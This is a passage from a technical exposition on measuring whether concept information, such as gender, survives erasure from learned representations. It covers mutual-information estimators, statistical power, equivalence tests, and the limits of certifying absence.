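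In the worked example, let ε be 0.5 bits. For eraser A, the surplus is 50 bits in the first block and 10 in the second, or 60 in total. The loss is 0.60 with 100 training labels and 0.40 with 200, so the sample complexity is between 100 and 200 labels. For eraser B, the loss never falls to 0.5. The surplus so far is 50 + 52 + 100 + 270 = 472 bits, and we can conclude only that the probe needs more than 400 labels.

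Whitney and colleagues also compared three layers of ELMo on part of speech. Layer 0 had the shortest code with 461 words, but layer 1 had the shortest with 474,838. At a tolerance of 0.1, the sample complexity was about 238,000 words for layer 1 and about 475,000 for layer 2. Layer 0 did not reach that tolerance with all the available data.

Sample complexity is useful here because it counts labelled examples, which an adversary must obtain. The tolerance ε should depend on how accurate a prediction would have to be to cause harm. If the labels are balanced and a probe is right 60% of the time, always with 60% confidence, its loss is 0.97 bits. An evaluator who considers that harmful would set ε to 0.97. Eraser B then fails because a probe can reach that loss with at most 400 labelled people, even though the codelength after erasure is 97% of the uncoded length.

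After perfect erasure, no probe would reach a tolerance below the entropy of the labels, so the sample complexity at that tolerance would be infinite. A finite test can only show that a particular probe needs more labels than the evaluator had. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that their measures still depend on the learning algorithm, and suggest combining several. An evaluator can run several probe families, find the smallest number of labels with which any of them succeeds, and report that number after confirming the result on fresh data.

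## Estimating mutual information between representations and labels

Mutual information, I(X; Z), measures what the best possible predictor would gain, so unlike probe scores, usable information and codelength, it does not depend on which predictors the evaluator tries. If an evaluator knew that an erased representation held at most 0.02 bits about gender, that bound would apply to every attacker, using any current or future method. But the evaluator has to estimate I(X; Z) from a finite sample, and the available estimators are much better at showing that information is present than that it is gone.

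Applying an invertible function to the representations leaves their mutual information with the labels unchanged, since anyone can undo the function before predicting. An eraser that only transforms the vectors invertibly therefore cannot lower it. HSIC, the dependence measure that some nonlinear erasers minimise, can change under such a transformation. Simai and colleagues note that its value depends on the kernel and its width. With a fixed kernel, shrinking every vector tenfold can lower HSIC without removing any information.

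### Why a linear eraser can leave it almost untouched

LEACE removes one direction for a binary concept, but the other directions may also contain information about it. Suppose each of 768 independent, normally distributed coordinates has variance 1 in one class and 1.2 in the other. A single coordinate carries about 0.003 bits of information about the class, but the sum of all 768 squares identifies the class about 96% of the time, so together the coordinates carry at least 0.77 bits. If the class means also differ, LEACE equalises them by removing one direction, and the remaining 767 still identify the class about 96% of the time.

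The same is true of the face embeddings described earlier. After LEACE, the neural network predicted gender with 96.0% accuracy, so if the classes are balanced, at least 0.76 of the possible 1 bit of information about gender remained.

Mutual information also depends on which population the evaluator considers. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines perfect erasure as zero mutual information and treats word vectors as a finite list in which no vector belongs to both classes. Each vector therefore determines its label, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the labels. Any edit that keeps the vectors distinct, as LEACE normally does, leaves this value unchanged. The value is right for an adversary who holds a labelled copy of the list, but it doesn't indicate how well anyone could predict the labels of new words.

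### The classifier bound

The simplest estimator is a probe's saving in held-out log loss, which also estimates usable information. If q(z | x) is the probability that the probe gives to label z, then

I(X; Z) ≥ H(Z) − E[−log₂ q(Z | X)],

which is the label entropy minus the expected log loss. The shortfall is the average of

Σ p(z | x) log₂ (p(z | x) / q(z | x)),

where p is the true probability and the sum runs over the labels. This quantity is never negative, and it is zero only when the probe's probabilities are exactly right. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) divides the bound by H(Z), which gives the share of the label entropy that the probe recovers.

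Apart from sampling error in the test set, which is small, the estimate can only be too low. For example, if a probe gives every prediction 58% confidence and is right 58% of the time, the estimate from 10,000 test examples is about 0.02 bits, with a standard error of about 0.002. In hundreds of dimensions, underestimation is the larger problem because of the overfitting calculated earlier.

### Nearest-neighbour estimators

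Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, adapted a nearest-neighbour method to the case where one variable is a label. It needs the vectors, their labels and a small number k, for which Ross recommends 3:

1. For each example, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the examples with the same label.
2. Count how many examples of any label lie within that distance. Call this number m.
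3. Average over all the examples and compute

I ≈ ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(N_z)⟩ + ψ(k) − ⟨ψ(m)⟩.

N is the number of examples, N_z is the number that share a given example's label, and the angle brackets denote averages. The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, so the result is in nats, each equal to 1.44 bits.

With balanced classes, the first two terms come to ln 2 nats, or 1 bit. If no example of the other class lies within the distance, m equals k and the example contributes the full bit. If the third-nearest neighbour with the same label is the sixth-nearest overall, the example contributes −0.09 nats. The contributions average about zero when the labels are unrelated to the vectors.

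Ross tested the estimator on single numbers with three possible labels, using datasets of 400 or 10,000 examples. It was far more accurate than sorting the numbers into bins, unless the bin size happened to be right. The best bin size was about 100 examples for one distribution and 600 for another. Smaller bins gave estimates that were too high, and larger bins too low.

The method assumes that the density of examples hardly changes within the distance to the k-th neighbour. In hundreds of dimensions even the nearest neighbours are far away, so the estimate is usually too low. Suppose the class means differ by one standard deviation in one of 768 coordinates, and the other coordinates are noise. The mutual information is then 0.16 bits, and the best probe is right 69% of the time. But the average squared distance between two vectors is 1,536 within a class and 1,537 between classes. With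 10,000 balanced examples and k = 3, Ross's estimate would be about 0.04 bits, according to a rough calculation.

### Neural variational estimators

MINE, the Mutual Information Neural Estimator, trains a network T to give high scores to true pairs of vector and label and low scores to pairs made by shuffling the labels. It maximises

E_true[T(x, z)] − ln E_shuffled[e^T(x, z)].

For any fixed T, the exact value of this expression is a lower bound on the mutual information in nats. When z is a label, MINE adds little to an ordinary probe. If T is ln(q(z | x) / p(z)) for some classifier q, the average of e^T over shuffled pairs is 1, so the second term is zero and the first is the classifier bound. A classifier sums the probabilities of the possible labels exactly, while MINE has to estimate the corresponding average from samples. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of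 Mutual Information* (2023) also connects MINE's objective with probe training.

InfoNCE takes a batch of K pairs and asks the network to pick out each vector's own label from the K labels in the batch:

ln K + average of ln[e^T(xᵢ, zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^T(xᵢ, zⱼ)].

This lower bound cannot exceed ln K nats for a batch of K examples, which is 7 bits when K = 128. The cap does not matter for a binary concept. Half the labels in a balanced batch are identical, so even a perfect network can only narrow the choice to K/2 of them. The bound is then ln K − ln(K/2) = ln 2 nats, or 1 bit, which is the correct value.

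Both estimators can overestimate mutual information. MINE subtracts the logarithm of a sample average, which is too low on average, so its estimate is too high. A network can also memorise its training pairs. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, found that estimates on training data rose past the true value without any visible sign, while estimates on held-out data rose and then collapsed. They stop training at the held-out peak but report the estimate from the training data, and check how it changes when they split the data into smaller subsets. This corrects for underestimation. For a claim of leakage, the held-out value is safer, because a training estimate can be positive even when the true value is zero.

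Their results for 500-dimensional vectors depended on how widely the information was spread. When ten hidden variables linked two sets of vectors with 4 bits of mutual information, a few hundred examples were enough for an accurate estimate. When 500 hidden variables shared the same 4 bits, the estimate was far too low even with about 100,000 examples. The comparison with labels is loose because a label has only one dimension, but an eraser can also leave information spread thinly over many directions, as in the example with variances of 1 and 1.2.

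### Estimators on slices

Slicing avoids high dimensions by projecting the vectors onto one direction, or a few, and estimating the information there:

average slice = E_θ[I(θ · X; Z)], best slice = max_θ I(θ · X; Z),

where θ is a direction of length 1. Processing cannot add mutual information, so the true value for every slice is at most I(X; Z). Slices can reveal some concepts that linear probes miss, such as sign agreement: the sum of the two coordinates is ±2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ.

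The average mutual information over all directions is zero only if X and Z are independent, but it can be too small to measure even when they are dependent. For the concept that shifts one of 768 coordinates, the average slice carries about 0.0002 bits, compared with 0.16 in the full vector. The best slice recovers all 0.16 bits, but finding it means searching 768 dimensions, with the same risks of overfitting and poor optimisation as training a probe. The slice also has to be selected on separate data, as a probe or layer does.

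Slices are mostly used to train erasers. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Infomin Learning*, use a slice-based substitute for mutual information that needs no neural estimator. *Max-Sliced Mutual Information* (2023) reports that searching for the best multidimensional slices removed more information about a sensitive attribute from census data than an earlier slicing method. It measured the remaining information by the highest correlation that two neural networks could find between a function of the vector and a function of the attribute.

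### Lower bounds, upper bounds and the logarithmic limit

The classifier bound, MINE, InfoNCE and sliced mutual information all give lower bounds on the mutual information, so a value near zero may mean either that little information is left or that the estimator failed to detect it. Ross's estimator gives neither a lower nor an upper bound.

Some limits on estimation apply to every method. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered lower bounds that hold with 99% confidence whatever the distribution of the data. They proved that any such bound computed from N ≥ 50 examples will, with probability at least 96%, be no higher than

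2 ln N + 5 nats.

A sample of N examples with no repeated values looks much the same whether it came from an astronomical number of possible values or from a few times N². If there are only a few times N² possible values, the entropy is only about 2 ln N nats plus a constant, and mutual information cannot exceed entropy. A lower bound on mutual information that is valid for every distribution has to allow for this possibility, so it cannot exceed about 2 ln N nats plus a constant for such a sample.

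For 10,000 examples the limit is 23.4 nats, or about 34 bits. This limit matters for two images that share hundreds of bits, but a representation can share at most 1 bit with a binary concept. Even the identity of one of 1,172 equally common speakers takes only 10.2 bits. McAllester and Stratos also show that rare, enormous values of e^T can ruin MINE's estimate, but with a balanced binary label e^T never needs to exceed 2, so this problem largely disappears. They also found an error in the original proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of examples.

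Checking erasure requires an upper bound on the remaining information, but no method can provide a useful one for arbitrary distributions, as the next section explains. One approach models the density of the vectors, overall and within each class, and subtracts the average within-class entropy from the overall entropy. McAllester and Stratos propose such an estimator for large amounts of information and state that it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. It is poorly suited to erasure because the entropies can be very large compared with the information being measured. The entropy of 768 independent standard normal coordinates is about 1,090 nats, so an error of 0.1% in one of the two terms is larger than the maximum information in a binary concept.

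Mutual information has a known upper bound when the eraser adds noise of a known size. If no two vectors are more than a distance D apart before the eraser adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, the noisy vectors share at most D²/(4σ²) nats of mutual information with a balanced binary concept. Guaranteeing at most 0.02 bits this way requires σ to be more than four times D, which would leave the vectors nearly useless.

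If the eraser outputs only a few distinct vectors, mutual information can also be estimated by counting. This estimate is biased upward, which is the cautious direction because it tends to overstate how much of the concept survives. For example, ten on/off units have 1,024 possible outputs, and with 10,000 examples the estimate would average about 0.07 bits even if the concept were completely gone.

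### Accuracy on benchmarks

Benchmarks use artificial data for which the true mutual information is known. Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Normal*, ran nine estimators on forty such tasks with 10,000 examples each. KSG, the nearest-neighbour method for two continuous variables, did well in low dimensions. On tasks where only two pairs of coordinates were related and the rest were noise, its estimate was about 70% of the true value when each variable had five dimensions and 10% when each had twenty-five. Neural estimators did better. On a similar task with twenty-five dimensions, *On the Properties and Estimation of Pointwise Mutual Information Profiles* (2023) reports average estimates from 0.18 to 1.08 nats for six estimators, where the true value was 1.02.

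Mutual information is attractive because invertible transformations leave it unchanged, but Czyż and colleagues also found that estimates of it lack this invariance. Neural estimators were accurate up to about 5 nats on normally distributed data but failed at 2 nats after an invertible twist of the same data. An eraser could therefore lower the estimate without removing information, by making the vectors harder for the estimator to handle.

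Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, conclude that there is "no universal winner". One of their tests is close to the erasure setting. They paired image embeddings from the same class, so that the two embeddings shared only the class, and varied how much class information they shared. These are the errors in nats for embeddings of 16 numbers:

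| Estimator | True value 0 | True value 1.0 | True value 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WKL, another nearest-neighbour method | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.30 |
| MINE | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| InfoNCE | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| MINDE-C, based on a diffusion model | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| MINDE-J, based on a diffusion model | 4.06 | 4.14 | 6.50 |

WKL's errors match those of an estimator that always returns zero. Such an estimator would look perfect if tested only on unrelated data, such as representations paired with shuffled labels, because the true mutual information is zero. Testing it on the planted signals described earlier for probes would reveal the problem.

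On embeddings of 512 numbers, MINE and InfoNCE still had errors of at most 0.05 nats, while KSG did not finish in time and MINDE failed numerically. However, the network that produced these embeddings had learned to separate the classes, and the neural estimators failed completely on the uncompressed images. Information that survives erasure is more likely to resemble the class information in the uncompressed images.

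Results on Gaussian data may also not carry over to language models. *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (2024) found that every estimator it tested became inaccurate on Gaussian data with sixteen independent sources of information, but some remained accurate on images and sentence embeddings.

### Estimates in erasure and unlearning studies

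Most studies that report mutual information after erasure compute it with a probe, so their estimates agree with probe results by construction. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* measures usable information with a classifier. In its tests on artificial three-dimensional vectors, LEACE left a large amount of concept information by this measure. Two nonlinear erasers left little, but they also destroyed much of the other content.

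Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, come closer to an independent comparison. They first argue that a deterministic network whose layers map different inputs to different outputs cannot remove any information about a sensitive attribute. Their proof assumes that inputs stay distinct even when a layer is narrower than its input. That holds for almost any finite list of vectors, but not for continuous distributions, where a narrower layer merges some inputs. The argument also doesn't cover rounding or random noise.

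They then tested eight erasers on six datasets with software that automatically searches for the best classifier. With four deterministic erasers, the classifiers predicted the attribute well above chance at many or all privacy settings. With erasers whose outputs were random or rounded, the classifiers' performance approached chance at the stricter settings. One of these erasers, BinaryMI, directly calculates the mutual information between its on/off units and the attribute and trains to reduce it. Its direct calculation and the outside classifiers' results were consistent.

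Unlearning studies use similar estimates. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (2024) applies InfoNCE to a network's intermediate vectors. Like probes, this method finds leftover information that tests of the output miss. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) trains two logistic probes to predict whether a text belonged to the data to be forgotten. One probe uses the original model's vectors and the other uses the unlearned model's, with a penalty that pushes them to agree. The label entropy minus the probes' average log loss estimates the information that both models still share.

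Goel and colleagues describe this estimate as a lower bound, so a high value is good evidence of incomplete unlearning. A value near zero cannot certify success, although they suggest it could, because the true mutual information may be higher than the bound.

### Converting bits into accuracy

Fano's inequality turns mutual information into a limit on accuracy. For a balanced binary concept, any predictor with error rate e satisfies

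H_b(e) ≥ 1 − I(X; Z), where H_b(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

With 0.02 bits of mutual information, H_b(e) must be at least 0.98, so any predictor's error rate e is at least 41.7%.

| Mutual information | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.001 bits | 51.9% |
| 0.005 bits | 54.2% |
| 0.02 bits | 58.3% |
| 0.1 bits | 68.4% |
| 0.5 bits | 89.0% |

Goel and colleagues quote a looser version of the inequality. For a balanced binary label, its lower bound on the error rate is zero or negative, so the version above is needed here.

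The best predictor's accuracy is also at least 50% plus half the mutual information in bits, so 0.02 bits guarantees at least 51%. In the cases described earlier, accuracy is at the upper limit of 58.3% when the information is spread evenly over everyone, and at the lower limit of 51% when it is concentrated in 2% of people.

When the classes are unequal in size, the label entropy H(Z) replaces the 1 in Fano's inequality. If 10% of X-rays show a chest tube and the representation has 0.02 bits of mutual information with that label, a classifier can reach at most 90.6% accuracy, compared with 90% for always answering "no tube".

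The 58.3% ceiling on accuracy holds only if the true mutual information is at most 0.02 bits. If 0.02 is a lower bound obtained from a classifier, it implies only that some predictor is right at least 51% of the time, and the best predictor could still be right every time.

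## Statistical tests for the absence of concept information

A probe that scores 51% on balanced classes may have detected a trace of the concept, or its score may be due to chance. In the usual significance test, the evaluator assumes that there is no leakage and calculates how often chance alone would produce a score at least that high. If this would happen less than 5% of the time, the evaluator concludes that the concept has leaked. Otherwise the result is non-significant. This may only mean that the test set was too small, but it is easy to mistake for evidence that the concept is gone.

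### How many test examples it takes to detect a leak

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a leak of a given size. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, give an approximation for a probe whose true accuracy on balanced classes is 0.5 + ε. With n test examples and a one-sided 5% test,

power = Φ((ε√n − 1.645/2) / √(1/4 − ε²)).

Setting the power to 80% and solving for n gives

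n = ((1.645/2 + 0.842 √(1/4 − ε²)) / ε)².

| True accuracy of the probe | Test examples for 80% power | Power with 1,000 test examples |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 620 | 94% |
| 52% | 3,900 | 35% |
| 51% | 15,500 | 16% |

If the true accuracy is 51%, about five out of six tests with 1,000 examples will therefore miss the leak.

A confidence limit is more informative than a p-value here. Suppose the probe gets 50% of 1,000 test examples right. The standard error is 1.58 points, so the one-sided 95% upper limit is 50 + 1.645 × 1.58 ≈ 52.6%. The result is compatible with anything from no leakage to 2.6 points of leakage.

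That limit applies only to the probe the evaluator trained. In the earlier example with 5,376 coordinates, a probe trained on 7,200 labels reached 52.8% when 59.9% was possible. A larger test set would make the 52.8% estimate more precise but would not show that 59.9% was possible.

Comparing two erasers can also take thousands of examples. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, estimated the power of comparisons between probes by repeatedly drawing test samples and counting how often the difference was significant. They used McNemar's test, which ignores examples that both probes get right or both get wrong. If b examples are right only for the first probe and c only for the second, the statistic is

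χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

Their probes predicted whether a sentence was in the past or present tense, and BERT's vectors usually beat GloVe's by three to five points. A test set of 1,024 sentences was too small to show this reliably, but 4,096 were enough.

Zhu and colleagues also compared logistic regression with a small neural network on a word-order task. The difference was not significant even with 16,384 test sentences, and they concluded that the two probes did not differ. But the average gap between the probes was 1.3 points, and a non-significant result does not rule out a gap of that size, so supporting their conclusion requires a different kind of test.

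### Classifier tests and permutation tests

A probe evaluation is already a *classifier two-sample test*. The two samples are the erased vectors of women and the erased vectors of men, and the null hypothesis is that both come from the same distribution. Lopez-Paz and Oquab pool the samples, shuffle them and split them in two. They train a classifier on one part, count its correct answers on the other, and compare the count with what coin tosses would produce.

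Splitting the data reduces the test's power, because a larger training set gives a better classifier and a larger test set gives a more precise score. Suppose there are 1,000 people, vectors of 768 numbers, and class means half a standard deviation apart. Under the formula used earlier for a probe with few labels, an even split is close to the best choice, but its power is only about 22%. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists the data lost to splitting as one of two weaknesses of classifier tests. The other is that accuracy is a coarse statistic, since it counts a narrow miss and a confident error equally. AUROC and log loss keep more of the information in the probe's output.

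Accuracy can also hide leakage when the classes are unequal in size. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) recommends moving the classifier's cutoff so that errors on both classes count equally. For the chest-tube probe described earlier, reaching 80% power would take about 34,000 X-rays when testing accuracy against a fixed 90%, but about a hundred when testing balanced accuracy.

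A *permutation test* works with any score, including those whose distribution under luck has no simple formula:

1. Compute the score with the true concept labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the people and compute the score again.
3. Repeat this B times, and count the number b of shuffles whose score is at least as high as the true one.
4. The p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + B).

With 19 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, so evaluators normally use several hundred or more. If each person contributes several vectors, all of that person's vectors must receive the same shuffled label, or the shuffled scores will vary too little.

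A permutation test can shuffle a probe's labels in two ways. Shuffling only the test labels is quick and shows whether one trained probe performs better than chance. Shuffling all the labels and retraining takes longer but tests the whole procedure, including any selection of the best probe from many. Neither version can detect concept information that the probe cannot pick up.

### Kernel tests: MMD and HSIC

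Kernel tests need no classifier and no split. The *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, compares how similar vectors are within each class with how similar they are across classes:

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y).

Here X and X′ are the vectors of two random women, Y and Y′ are the vectors of two random men, and k is a kernel such as the radial basis function. With a characteristic kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The evaluator estimates MMD from all the vectors and uses a permutation test to judge whether the estimate is larger than expected by chance.

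HSIC is nearly the same quantity when the concept has two values. If the label kernel is 1 for equal labels and 0 for different ones, and p is the share of women, then

HSIC = 2p²(1 − p)² MMD².

Shuffling the labels does not change p, so permutation tests based on MMD and HSIC are equivalent. HSIC can also handle continuous concepts, such as age.

Using all the data can increase a test's power considerably. In the example with 1,000 people and class means half a standard deviation apart, a kernel test with a wide radial basis function has a power of about 48%, compared with 22% for the classifier.

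However, a wide kernel mostly measures differences in means and can miss differences in spread. Suppose the vectors have 768 coordinates, the kernel has the default width described earlier, and only one coordinate depends on the concept. If that coordinate's mean differs by one standard deviation between the classes, a rough calculation suggests that about 400 people are enough for 80% power. If its variance is instead 1 in one class and 9 in the other, the coordinate carries more information about the concept (0.27 bits instead of 0.16), but the test needs more than 3,000 people. If the evaluator first rescales every coordinate to variance 1, as is common, that number rises to about 78,000. A narrower kernel detects finer differences, but in high dimensions it gives each vector almost no similarity to any other.

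Neither approach is always better. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a few hundred test examples to tell apart research papers from different fields. The classifier test detected the difference in every trial of all five comparisons, and the standard MMD test detected it in 88% to 100% of trials. More generally, according to *BET on Independence* (2016), many tests that make no assumptions about the distribution do not have uniform power over the possible forms of dependence.

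### Permuting labels on the eraser's fitting data

A permutation test is invalid on the data used to fit the eraser. The test assumes that the true labels are interchangeable with shuffled ones if there is no leakage. This assumption fails on the fitting data because LEACE has used the true labels to make their covariance with the vectors exactly zero, while shuffled labels still have small covariances by chance.

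Suppose an evaluator fits LEACE to 10,000 balanced vectors of 768 numbers, then trains and scores a linear probe on the same vectors. The AUROC is exactly 0.5 with the true labels but about 0.65 with shuffled labels, because the probe overfits to them. Every shuffled score is higher than the true one, so the p-value is 1, however much leakage there would be on new people. A kernel test has the same problem, especially with a wide kernel, which mostly measures the difference in means that LEACE has just removed.

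The remedy is to fit the eraser on data from other people, keep it fixed, and shuffle labels only in the data used to train and test the probe. He et al. do this to measure how high an attacker can score by chance, shuffling the labels in the attacker's training data, which the eraser never used.

### Equivalence testing

To show that leakage is small, the evaluator has to reverse the hypotheses. In an *equivalence test*, the null hypothesis is that leakage is at least as large as a margin fixed beforehand. The evaluator claims successful erasure only if they can reject this hypothesis, which requires the upper confidence limit for leakage to be below the margin.

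Suppose the margin is 52% accuracy on balanced classes. A probe that scores 50% on 1,000 examples fails the test because the upper confidence limit is 52.6%. The same score on 2,000 examples passes, with an upper limit of 51.8%. If the probe's true accuracy is 50%, about 3,900 test examples give an 80% chance of passing. If it is 51%, the same chance requires about 15,500. A small test set makes this test harder to pass, whereas it makes an ordinary significance test more likely to miss remaining concept information.

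An adversary can reverse a probe's predictions, so the evaluator should also set a lower margin. They run one test against 52% and another against 48%, and claim equivalence only if both succeed.

The margin should reflect how much leakage would be harmful. He and colleagues derived theirs from noise instead. They measured AUROC among people with the same task label, shuffled the concept labels within those groups, and retrained the attacker many times. The margin is the larger of 0.02 and the distance from 0.5 to the 97.5th percentile of the shuffled scores. It was 0.0233 on the celebrity photographs and 0.0785 on the chest X-rays.

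They use this margin to test whether leakage exceeds what noise would produce, and whether a modified eraser leaks more than LEACE by at least that amount. Neither is a test of absence, and they state that the margin is a threshold for detecting leakage, not an amount they consider acceptable. If it were used as a standard for successful erasure, poor experiments would meet it more easily, because shuffled scores vary more when there are fewer people, so a smaller data set gives a wider margin. The X-ray margin also comes from only 20 shuffles, so the 97.5th percentile is close to the highest shuffled score.

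### Many probes and many concepts

Whether an evaluator needs to correct for multiple tests depends on the claim. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, so an evaluator who wants to report which probes found leakage has to correct for this. Holm's method sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

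He and colleagues applied the correction to twelve tests on the photographs and three on the X-rays, and it changed one of their conclusions. On the photographs, the uncorrected p-values for the claim that the modified eraser does less damage to task performance were between 0.014 and 0.039 for the four image models. After correction they were between 0.056 and 0.109, so the tests no longer supported the claim.

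The claim that none of 20 probes exceeds the margin needs no correction for multiple testing if every probe passes its own 5% equivalence test. If any probe truly exceeds the margin, it has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the overall claim has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. The same applies to a claim that an eraser removed all 20 concepts. But an evaluator who tests 20 concepts and reports only the ones that passed does need a correction.

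Requiring every test to pass takes more data. If all 20 concepts are gone and each independent test has an 80% chance of passing, all 20 tests will pass only about 1% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% requires about two and a half times as many test examples per concept, or about 9,700 for the 52% margin.

### Probe seeds and eraser refits

The standard error of a test score measures only the variation due to which people are in the test set. It treats the eraser and the probe as fixed, although a new random seed would change the probe and new fitting data would change the eraser. He et al. computed confidence intervals by resampling the people in the test data 1,000 times and acknowledged that these intervals leave out variation from retraining. Zhu et al. trained five probes with different seeds on each data set and counted significant results across all five.

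Which sources of variation to account for depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. A hospital about to release one set of vectors needs to know about only one eraser, so it can ignore variation between refits. It still needs to account for variation between probe seeds, because an adversary can train many probes and keep the best.

A claim about a *method* has to cover refits. Suppose an evaluator fits the eraser to five separate samples, and the probe's accuracy averages 50.5% with a standard deviation of one point between refits. With only five values, the one-sided 95% upper limit is

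50.5 + 2.13 × 1/√5 ≈ 51.5%.

Testing each eraser on more people would not remove the differences between refits. If the five erasers come from five-fold cross-validation, any two of them share three quarters of their fitting data. Their scores then tend to vary too little, so the formula gives an upper limit that is too low.

### Why no test can certify absence for every distribution

Equivalence testing can put an upper bound on the accuracy of a particular probe. Showing that no concept information remains would require a bound that holds for every possible predictor, and no test can provide one for continuous vectors without assumptions about the distribution.

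Divide the space of vectors into M equally likely cells, and toss a coin for each cell to decide whether everyone in it is a woman or a man. The vector then determines the label, so the mutual information is a full bit. But an evaluator who sees n people, no two of them in the same cell, sees labels that are independent coin tosses. The data look exactly as they would if the concept were gone. The probability that any two people share a cell is at most

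n(n − 1) / (2M),

which for 10,000 people and a trillion cells is 0.005%.

Any test therefore certifies absence almost equally often in both situations. A test that wrongly certifies absence at most 5% of the time can correctly certify it at most about 5% of the time, even when erasure is perfect. Collecting more data does not help, because for every sample size there is a pattern too fine for the test to detect reliably.

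Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves a related limit for confidence intervals that must contain the true probability of a label given the vector 95% of the time, for every distribution. If that probability is 0.5 everywhere, as it would be after perfect erasure of a balanced concept, Barber's bound implies that the intervals have an average length of at least 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1, for any sample size. The intuition, given by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, is that the same data points fit both a smooth relationship with a lot of noise and a jagged one with almost none.

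Computers store numbers with finite precision, so the number of possible vectors is finite, but it is too large for this to help in practice. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) shows that, for equally likely values, such intervals can become short only if the number of values is well below n², where n is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, that means well below 100 million, and there are far more possible vectors than that even with 768 numbers of 16 bits each.

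Tests for conditional leakage have similar limits. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (2026) proves negative results about tests of whether two variables are independent once a third is known, and these results hold even for distributions with smooth densities. When the third variable is a task label with a few values, the evaluator can still test for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among examples with the same task label.

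Patterns this fine are contrived, and an adversary with only n labelled people could not learn them either. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) shows the same limit on learning with a far coarser pattern of 2n intervals. For any learning method, there is such a pattern on which, with probability at least 1/7, the method has an error rate of at least 1/8 after seeing n examples. The argument matters more if an adversary could know the pattern by other means, as when the vector contains the label in encrypted form. The test data cannot rule that out without an assumption about the eraser or the adversary.

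### Certificates for a limited class of predictors

One way to obtain a certificate is to restrict the predictors. For a single fixed predictor, the chance that its true accuracy exceeds its accuracy on n examples by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). For a finite class F, the chance that this happens to any member is at most |F| times as large. Setting that to 5% gives

n = ln(|F| / 0.05) / (2ε²).

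A linear classifier for 768-dimensional vectors has 769 weights. If each is a 32-bit number, there are at most 2^(32 × 769) such classifiers. Estimating the accuracy of all of them to within five percentage points takes about 3.4 million examples, and to within two points about 21 million. The evaluator also has to find the highest accuracy any of them reaches on the sample, which is computationally hard.

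Zhu and colleagues use a similar bound to recommend training set sizes, but they count far too few classifiers. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, they multiply 2³² by the number of weights instead of raising it to that power. They calculate that with 65,536 training examples, the trained probe is within 3.9 points of the best one. With the correct count, the bound is 167 points, which is too large to exclude anything. The mistake affects their recommended training sizes but not their power measurements.

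Even a tight bound would apply only to the chosen class of models. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) object in *FARE* that whoever releases the vectors cannot control which model a recipient will train.

### Certificates for representations with finitely many values

The other way is to restrict the representation. FARE is an encoder that sorts people into k cells with a decision tree and gives everyone in a cell the same vector. An adversary then learns only which cell a person is in, and the best possible guess is the group that is more likely to produce that cell. With p₀ and p₁ for the probabilities of a cell in the two groups, no adversary's balanced accuracy can exceed

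½ Σ max(p₀(cell), p₁(cell)).

Each term is a proportion that the evaluator can estimate by counting. Jovanović and colleagues turn the counts into a certificate in four steps:

1. Use the training data to bound the overall share of each group.
2. Use separate validation data to bound the share of each group within every cell. Each cell gets an equal part of the permitted error probability, so that all the bounds hold together.
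3. Use test data to bound the average of these limits over the population. The result, S, is an upper limit on the balanced accuracy of any adversary.
4. Report 2S − 1, which limits how much the rate of positive decisions can differ between the groups, for any classifier trained on the cells.

The three sources of error add up to at most 5%, and the procedure assumes nothing about the distribution or about the classifiers.

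The certificate's limit on balanced accuracy depends heavily on the number of cells. Suppose the groups are equally common, every cell contains equal numbers of both, and nearly all of the 5% goes to the second step. The limit is about 54.5% with ten cells of 1,000 people each and about 67% with a hundred cells of 100 people each, although the total number of people is the same and the cells carry no information about group in either case.

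Jovanović and colleagues examined one encoder on a set of health records, with age as the concept. A small neural network trained for the task was 79.3% accurate, and its rate of positive decisions differed between the age groups by 26.2 points. The certificate limited this difference to at most 39.1 points for any classifier, so no adversary could predict the age group with a balanced accuracy above 69.6%. They then trained 24 other classifiers, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some had a larger difference than the original network, but all stayed below 39.1 points.

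The certificate can also be much looser. When the health encoders were reused for five other prediction tasks, with the measured difference kept to at most five points, the certificates ranged from 12 to 57 points. The certificates apply only to new people from the same population, and only if the evaluator fixed the encoder before looking at the validation data.

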